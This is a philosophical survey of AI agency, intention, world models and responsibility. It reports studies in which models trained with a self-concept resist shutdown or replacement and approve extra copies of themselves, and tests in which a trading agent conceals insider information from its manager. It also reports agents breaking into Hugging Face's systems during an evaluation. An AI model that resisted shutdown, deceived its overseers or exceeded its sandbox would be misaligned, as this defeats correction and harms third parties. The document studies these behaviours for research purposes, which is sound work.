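Researchers use graphs of this kind to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it has a reason to control that variable as a means to an end. In a 2021 analysis by Tom Everitt and colleagues, this incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Misidentifying the agent can therefore hide an incentive and make a system look safer than it is.

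Kenton and colleagues show this with a common design for reinforcement learning, the actor-critic system. One component, the critic, estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the other, the actor, takes the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the environment, the state determines the reward, and training adjusts the critic so that its estimates match the rewards.

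The actor-critic system as a whole picks actions for the sake of the reward, but an analyst could miss this by drawing the critic as the only agent because the actor just follows its advice. In the resulting graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's estimate to its score for accuracy, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence either of them.

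The search procedure finds two agents here. The actor's policy responds to changes in how the critic scores its action, and the critic's responds to changes in how the environment produces rewards. The 2021 criterion is for single agents, so it does not apply to this graph. But in a coarser graph that treats the actor and critic as one agent, the criterion correctly finds an incentive to influence the state and the reward.

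A graph can also mislead when it shows the right agent but omits links between rules. Some people worry that content recommendation algorithms push users towards extreme views, because these users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the algorithm for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In their graph, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so they judged the design safe.

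But developers often build such a model from records of past clicks. The model's predictions, and so the algorithm's policy, then depend on how people change their minds after seeing a recommendation. In the mechanised graph, a path leads from the rule for changing opinions through the rule for predicted clicks to the policy. The algorithm would adapt to the way its recommendations change people, which on Kenton and colleagues' definition is a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way. They note that Everitt and colleagues probably had another way of predicting clicks in mind. Because the ordinary graph is the same in both cases, they recommend relying on this kind of analysis only when no rules except the agents' policies depend on other rules.

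### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what distinguishes a rule from an ordinary variable. One can redraw the mouse's situation so that the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes before it moves. The causal structure is the same, but the search procedure no longer finds an agent. The same problem arises in deciding whether a model's policy changes during a conversation. The paper also objects that the procedure gives only a yes or no answer and is hard to apply in practice.

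Their alternative starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a goal U, it is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions D, where Pa_D is what the system observes before making decision D and n_D is the number of options it has. The maximum is over a set of model policies π*, one for each level of success at the goal. Each is the most random policy that reaches that level. The measure therefore compares the prediction that the system pursues U with some degree of skill to the prediction that it chooses at random.

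Suppose the mouse can see where the cheese is, there is no ice, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy does the same, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since this is just as unlikely to be an accident. A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

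The measure gives lower scores for easier goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small simulated world with a cliff, where the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when any of three squares would do. More policies do well at the easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at it.

Like the search procedure, the measure depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative.

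The blocked pipe raises a harder problem. Suppose we model the rock's size as a decision with ten options, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock has that size every time, so it gets the maximum score, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The measure depends only on what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure, by Laurent Orseau and others, for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not carry over to new circumstances, and suggest also computing it after interventions. If we widened the pipe, the rock would stop looking like something that aims to block it. But this repair brings back Kenton and colleagues' idea that finding an agent requires changing the consequences.

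### Intended effects and side effects

A goal-directed agent does not intend everything it brings about. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but that isn't why he lights it.

To separate the two effects, Ward and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have reason to act if the effect were going to happen anyway. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if, were another action guaranteed to cause that outcome too, the other action would be at least as good for the agent. Suppose Bob's policy pays $50,000 and the garage is worth $20,000 to him. His options are then worth

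| Option | Value to Bob |
|---|---|
| Burn the garage | $30,000 |
| Leave the garage alone | $0 |
| Leave it alone, with the insurance money guaranteed | $50,000 |
| Leave it alone, with the loss of Alice's car guaranteed | $0 |

With the money guaranteed, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. Guaranteeing the loss of the car gives him no reason to leave the garage alone, so he does not intend to destroy it. In general, if π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative and Y is a set of outcomes, the condition is

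E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y held as it would be under π]

The set Y must also be as small as possible. Otherwise the money and the car could count as intended together, since guaranteeing both would also make the fire pointless. Sometimes the smallest set contains several outcomes. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and none of these would be enough without the others. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she also receives.

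The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans, and if someone might switch it off first, it intends to prevent that too. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent intends an outcome only if the graph has a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility, which an instrumental control incentive also requires.

They also proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual (token) cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. If the outcome would have been the same under the alternative, guaranteeing it would change nothing, so it would not belong to the smallest set. An agent therefore cannot intend to cause what it believes it cannot affect. According to Ward and colleagues, an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner allowed such intentions. For an algorithm that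 earns reward while people watch videos, that definition implied that the algorithm intends people to watch only when they fall asleep with the app running, because that is the best outcome for the algorithm, even though it cannot make them fall asleep.

The theorem is about the agent's beliefs and does not guarantee that the decision is a cause in the real world. A man may flip a disconnected switch just as someone else turns on the light. In his own model, flipping the switch caused the light to come on, but it did not.

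The proof also relies on a simple counterfactual test, which gives an odd result when there is a backup cause. Suppose the woman hailing a taxi knows that a doctor will raise her arm with a wire if she does not raise it herself. Her arm will go up whatever she decides, so on this definition she does not intentionally cause it to go up, even if she raises it herself, though most people would probably say that she does.

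Deviant causes are a problem too. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They explain that Louis did not intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But Davidson's climber knows whom he is holding. If the other man were certain to fall anyway, holding on would rid the climber of the weight just as well as letting go. So if opening his hand counts as a decision, the definition implies that he intended the fall.

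Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his hand opens. Kenton and colleagues' test does not clearly rule this out as an intentional action, because the hand's behaviour depends on its consequences. If the climber learned that a second rope was holding the other man, the thought of letting go would not unnerve him and his hand would stay closed. A different change would reveal the panic. If he could drop the other man only by squeezing a clip, someone in control of his hand would squeeze, whereas panic would still open it. The test can therefore distinguish panic from intentional action, but only if the experimenter thinks of the right change.

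### Testing machines for intentions

Because it is hard to inspect an AI system's causal model, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system behaves differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system does the best it can after every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

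They applied the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

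Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

Another case shows how such a test can go wrong. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. In Woodward and Hitchcock's terms, the sentence was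 not a proper intervention on what the user knew, because it could also affect the reply in other ways.

The aspirin result has a further weakness. A printed first-aid guide might have one page for people who have called an ambulance and another for people who haven't. Its advice would change in the same way, but nobody thinks the guide intends anything. As with the thermostat, we might attribute the intention to the people who wrote it. Testing a model on situations its developers could not have foreseen would help rule out this explanation.

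### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Adapting to unforeseen changes seems to require knowing how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions under a large enough range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a program has to guess whether a cabin is warm, without seeing a thermometer. We want to find out how often it thinks the cabin is warm when nobody interferes. We tell the program that we will heat the cabin with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. If the cabin is normally warm on 30 days in 100, the probability that it is warm is now

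m + (1 − m) × 0.30

which is more than one half when m is greater than 2/7. A program that always makes the better guess will switch from "cold" to "warm" at that point, and from the 2/7 we can calculate the 0.30. Repeating this with mixtures of other interventions reveals which variables affect the result, and how.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as those in which a variable affects how widely the results vary but never which decision is best. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the model we recover is slightly inaccurate and may lack weak causal links. More importantly, the theorem applies only when the agent's decisions do not affect the environment on which its success depends, so it covers forecasting and classifying but not pushing, building or walking across ice.

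A later theorem covers agents that change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the rules never change and the agent sees everything. The agent follows a fixed policy that tells it what to do for each goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

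√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the mouse has a 0.75 probability of moving the way it chose and δ is 0.1, the error in estimating that probability is at most about 0.20 when the mouse can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.065 when it can handle 101. The estimate comes from giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its first move shows which way is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents that did not meet their standard of competence, and found that the estimates improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

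They proved that an agent that cares only about immediate results does not need such a model. It has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but that knowledge places no useful limits on the probabilities. Pursuing distant goals therefore requires more knowledge of what one's actions do than pursuing immediate ones.

Full observation makes the theorem easier to prove and prevents self-delusion, because no hidden fact can influence both the agent's action and the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the assumptions of full observation and deterministic behaviour, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to build a world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies the same question for decisions under uncertainty.

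What it means for an agent to "contain" a model is less clear. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the 2025 theorem, containing a world model means only that one can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy. An enormous table listing the right move for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, even if nothing used the table to make predictions.

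A frozen policy can contain such a model too. If a program learned to cross one kind of ice perfectly, we could calculate from its policy how slippery that ice was. But if the ice changed and the program moved as before, it would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to adapt when the effects of its actions change.

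## Whether AI systems are the source of what they do

Whether a language model passes the causal test for agency depends partly on whether we test its weights (the numbers that training sets) or its behaviour within one conversation. Asking whether an AI system is the source of what it does raises the same difficulty, because several things in a chatbot could be the agent.

### Which thing would be the agent

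Suppose a woman plans a trip with a chatbot. A server in New York may process her first message, one in Texas the next and one in California the third. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what she is talking to. He calls it a quasi-agent, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has any. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this approach concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience. But the mechanics matter here, because each candidate for the agent has a different kind of causal unity:

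| Candidate | What holds it together | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One training process produced them, and every copy comes from it | They run many unconnected conversations at once |
| A physical instance: the program running on one machine | Each state of the machine causes the next | A conversation can move between machines |
| A virtual instance: one model's run of one conversation, on any hardware | Earlier text causes later replies through the same weights | The service may switch models |
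| A thread: the conversation and its memory | Earlier text causes later replies through whichever model is running | Very different models may take turns |
| The character | Training produces similar dispositions in every conversation | Its appearances do not affect one another |
| The model with its tools and memory | Its outputs change records that it later reads | Anyone who edits the records changes the agent |

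According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers rejects the weights and the physical instance as candidates for the quasi-agent in a conversation, and does not favour the character. The weights fail Shoemaker's test for persons, which requires earlier states to give rise to later ones. If two conversations express the same opinions, it is because training shaped both, not because one affected the other. A user's first message does affect the twentieth reply, but only through the text of that conversation. Chalmers therefore identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory.

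Jonathan Birch concludes instead that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because so many separate processes produce it. Keeling and Street (2026) reject this argument in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, answers Birch by comparing the partner to an Amazon shopping cart, which customers can add to and come back to later even though machines around the world keep track of it. This is a good reply about persistence, but a shopping cart isn't an agent, so the comparison does not show that the partner is one.

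A thread can survive a change of model, as when a service passes a hard question to a slower model that reasons before answering. *Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance even in such cases. This view has some merit, because if one novelist finishes another's book, the first half causes much of what happens in the second, but the two writers do not become one author. Threads can also branch. If the woman asks the chatbot to answer again, the same text gets two continuations, which relate to it as Left and Right do to the woman whose brain the surgeons divided.

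Developers often give a model tools and stored notes so that it can carry out long tasks. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the model keeps nothing between calls, so any lasting identity has to come from external records. It also distinguishes recalling the parts of an identity from having that identity in effect. For example, an assistant may correctly say that it must never delete files, then later delete one because the rule was missing from the text it was reading.

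### Teaching a model what "I" means

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied what happens when a model learns to use "I" for one particular thing. They trained each of five open models in five ways, using 1,200 short dialogues each time. Each set of dialogues taught the model that it was one of five things (its weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences) and what would count as its end. None of the dialogues expressed a preference or said that ending would be bad. Hao and Ho cite *The artificial self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas and others, for the idea of the family as a self. A self defined by its goal needs no causal unity, because two systems that have never affected each other can pursue the same goal.

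Hao and Ho then described situations and asked the models to choose what to do, sampling 64 answers to most questions. In one situation, a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things and keep the rest. Each model became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end what it had learned to call itself. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points when that was the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. The models often became more willing to give up the other things, so they had not become more protective in general.

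Another situation resembled Parfit's machine that destroys a person and builds a replica. The maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to either an identical system or an unrelated one. Averages over the five models were:

| What the model had learned to call itself | Says an identical system is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
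|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models that identified with their weights mostly accepted the replica, as Parfit thought we should, while those that identified with a running process almost never did. The first four kinds of trained model also approved an extra copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of answers, although the copy would do nothing useful. Untrained models did so in 15 per cent of answers.

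These were answers to hypothetical questions, and no model could carry out its choice. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. We cannot tell from the results which candidate is the agent, since the same starting model could learn any of five incompatible answers. But the results suggest that by teaching a model what it is, developers influence what it protects. The dialogues did not teach the models to resist their own end, so that tendency presumably came from earlier training, including human writing in which people try to stay alive.

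### Explaining behaviour by choices

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

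List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour well. Someone who wants to know why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction learns little from a description of the operations in its logic gates. It is more useful to know what the car represented and was trying to achieve. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the agency is real. In 2025 Frank Martela applied similar conditions to language-model agents such as Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and concluded that they have functional free will.

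A computer's exact state may allow only one next action. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which the system is described. Suppose a chatbot aims to recommend a cheap way to reach Paris, and the computer could be in either of two exact states while having this aim. One state leads it to recommend the train and the other the bus. Both recommendations are therefore possible given the aim, even though each exact state allows only one. List holds that possibility given the aim is the kind that matters for free will.

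But a roulette wheel has alternatives in this sense too. Described only as spinning, it could stop on red or black, even if its exact speed determines which. List can answer that nobody needs to attribute goals to the wheel. That explains why the wheel isn't free, but an agent-causal theorist will still say that the chatbot could not have recommended anything else. The objection applies equally to people if their brains are deterministic, so it gives no reason to treat AI systems differently.

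List attributes free will to the whole system that makes choices rather than to the computer, just as we attribute it to a person rather than to her brain. This leaves open whether that system is a virtual instance, a thread or a model with its tools.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List's conditions capture only functional autonomy. It argues that the free will that grounds responsibility requires the capacity to revise one's ultimate ends in light of what one values, and that this capacity requires consciousness and attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought these attitudes central to holding people responsible. The article concludes that no current AI system has this kind of free will.

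People can pass this test if it lets them rely on values they already have. If it also requires them to have chosen those values, Galen Strawson's regress begins and nobody passes. So the test must allow values that come from elsewhere, and a model does not fail just because its developers gave it its values. Most of the difference between people and models then depends on consciousness. The article also warns that developers may escape blame by pointing to a system's agency. That is a reason to draw conclusions from List's view carefully, but it is not evidence against the view, since an employer can be to blame for what an employee does of her own free will.

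### Sampling and ownership

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models can be responsible for anything. He thinks responsibility requires an agent who can commit herself to what she does. Her thoughts must be about something for her, and she must be able to take her actions as her own. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if it is wrong, it is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model, because the model learns which words follow which, not what they refer to.

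Keshet is right that sampling, the random selection of each word, isn't choosing. But nerve cells also behave somewhat randomly, and on Franklin's view, chance in Alice's brain did not take away her control over whether to tell the truth. Developers can remove the randomness from a model by always taking the most likely word. Sampling therefore gives us no reason either to credit a model with choice or to deny that it makes choices before the sampling.

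Keshet also argues that training rewards a model for predicting words, not for understanding them. A similar argument would count against people, because natural selection rewards reproduction. In both cases, understanding could arise because it helps with the task being rewarded. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might well help a system predict text.

The argument about reference separates people from models that learn only from text, since people learn many words while looking at the things they stand for. Keshet extends it to models that also take in images and sound, because they often rely on text instead. But this is a matter of degree, and better models could rely on text less. His requirement of ownership is harder to assess. Models sometimes disown a word that someone else put into their answer, but this is a small part of what he asks for. A person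 who makes a promise, for example, can also recognise later that she broke it and accept the blame.

### Staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use a different argument to conclude that current language models are not agents. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, they reach this conclusion by applying the conditions from *Defining Agency*. A model does not build or repair itself, and engineers keep its servers running regardless of what it writes. Its goals come from training and prompts, not from what it needs to continue existing. It usually does nothing until someone sends it a message.

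People meet these conditions because they are alive, but some human actions fit them badly. A paralysed woman on a ventilator depends on a machine to breathe, yet she can refuse further treatment by blinking. Her refusal succeeds by her own standard, even though it will end her life. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that her body still maintains itself in other ways, and that she could not have come to care about anything without a living body. Their reply may explain how things come to matter to an agent, but not what makes her blink an intentional action. The argument is also limited to present systems, since a program that earned money to rent its own computers, and stopped running when the money ran out, might maintain itself in the required sense.

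### Evidence that internal states guide answers

List's third condition requires something like a belief to make a difference to what the model does. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. They made a false claim, such as that George Auriol worked in London (he worked in Paris), and then asked a factual question about it. To see which answer was stronger inside the model, they copied its activations at many points into a separate run that began "Sure, I'll tell you about" and checked which answer that run mentioned. Their score is the share of activations that yielded the true answer minus the share that yielded the false one.

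With no false claim, the median score was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. A false claim lowered the medians to −0.35 and 0.21, whereas mentioning the false answer in passing lowered them only to 0.34 and 0.49. Gemma moved further towards the false answer when the claim came from an encyclopedia (−0.40) than when it came from an anonymous Reddit post (−0.22).

The researchers then strengthened the activations for whichever answer the model had not chosen. Depending on the model and task, the balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. This is interventionist evidence that these internal states affect the answer. However, any shift in the intended direction counted as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same. It is also unclear whether the states are beliefs. A state that yields "London" might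 be a view about where Auriol worked, or it might just make the model more likely to say "London". The experiment did not test for anything like a desire.

In a further test, the models were given 30 labelled examples and then classified how strongly they represented an answer as low, medium or high. They were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time on factual questions, against 33 per cent by chance. When the researchers added activations for the false answer without changing the question, Gemma classified that answer as "high" 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. So the models have some access to their own states, though much less than Keshet requires for ownership.

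### Whose objective it is

Even if a model's internal states cause its behaviour, the objective might still be someone else's. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that, as far as anyone has shown, this is the case in experiments where models deceive people. It reports four tests on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

In the first, he told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text was the same in every run, so the model's state was too, and no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked, whereas two people who silently pick different numbers are in different states even if both say only "done". When he later asked what the models had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten options. When the text already stated a secret choice, that choice received about 99.9 per cent of the probability. A model that reports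 an earlier intention may therefore be describing one it never had.

The second test used factual questions about a log. Sampling could produce a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five sampled answers in those cases was false.

The other two tests were about a trading program called Alpha, which had used inside information and now had to report to its manager, Amy. The models' answers favoured hiding the information more when Amy did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This suggests that whether an answer could mislead her affected the models' choices. But the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were framed positively, and only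 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively.

Finally, Shkolnikov compared prompts that only gave Alpha a motive for concealing the source with prompts that also told it to do so. The explicit instruction increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models did not work out the whole strategy from the motive alone. Shkolnikov concludes that prompts and training can explain all the deception in these experiments, so there is no evidence that the models had a deceptive objective of their own.

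Genes, upbringing and circumstances might likewise explain everything a dishonest human trader does, but his greed is still his own. If an objective is an agent's own only when nothing outside the agent produced it, then Galen Strawson's regress applies and people have no objectives of their own either. Shkolnikov does not apply this standard to bacteria, which he counts as agents even though natural selection shaped them. He also cites Davidson, who required only that a reason cause the action, wherever the reason came from.

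Shkolnikov's remarks on persistence suggest a better test: whether the objective survives changes in the prompt and the situation. A greedy trader usually stays greedy when he changes jobs. If Alpha's dishonesty disappears when someone deletes a sentence about its role, the objective belonged to the role. The test is close to Bratman's view that lasting policies make up a person's own standpoint. People can pass it without having created themselves, and so could a model in which training had firmly established an objective.

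### Who answers for a breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Shkolnikov notes that the prompt gave the agents their objective, and that the surrounding software repeatedly called the model and controlled when the calls stopped. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

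Asking whether the agents were responsible raises several separate questions. When a dog steals meat from a neighbour's table, the dog causes the loss, and it acts for a reason, since it wants the meat. But its owner has to apologise and pay.

The agents' outputs helped cause the breach, since it would not have happened with different outputs. OpenAI also helped cause it by training the model and setting up the test. Its failure to keep the agents isolated was an omission, so an interventionist counts it as a cause but a simple process theorist does not.

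It is less certain that the agents acted for a reason. If METR is right, they broke in to learn about the scoring, and we would explain a person's break-in the same way. An experimenter could check this in a closed simulation by guaranteeing the agents that information and seeing whether they still broke in. Shkolnikov takes the incident as strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of malicious agency, because the objective came from outside. These views are compatible, since people often act for reasons that someone else gave them. OpenAI also had a reason for running the test, but it presumably did not intend the breach, since it did not need one to find out what its models could do.

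Being answerable means owing others an explanation, and perhaps an apology or compensation. Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, thinks this requires being aware of oneself as the one acting. In her example, Eva throws a cricket ball through a shop window without being aware of it. If we ask why she did it, she can only say that she didn't. Farina would not hold Eva morally responsible, though a recording might make her partly responsible in law. This is too strict as a general rule, because we blame a driver who falls asleep and hits someone, although we do so because he was aware of what he was doing earlier, when he felt tired and could have stopped.

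No candidate can clearly answer for the breach. The threads that carried it out have presumably ended. The weights may remain, but hundreds of agents that did not take part ran on the same weights, which keep no memory of what any agent did unless someone trains them on it. Someone could show the records to a new thread and ask it to explain the breach, but it might invent an explanation, as the models did with their secret choices. Retraining the weights might prevent another breach, but that is more like repairing a machine than blaming someone.

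OpenAI can explain what it decided, compensate Hugging Face and change how it works. It is responsible as developer for what it trained the model to do and the risks it knew about, and as evaluator for the task, the isolation and the monitoring. When the developer and evaluator are different organisations, the developer should also warn the evaluator about what the model tends to do. Keshet likewise leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. He argues for this by denying that models are agents, but a dog's owner has to pay for the damage it does even if the dog is an agent.

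Fourie observes that nobody has attributed the agents' actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the test. He separates legal agency from moral agency, as the law does when it lets a corporation make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An AI system could in principle have a similar status without being a moral agent, and Fourie thinks human and corporate responsibility may not cover every case. But a corporation usually has money and people who can change its policies. If an AI system with neither were the only party liable for the breach, Hugging Face could not collect damages.
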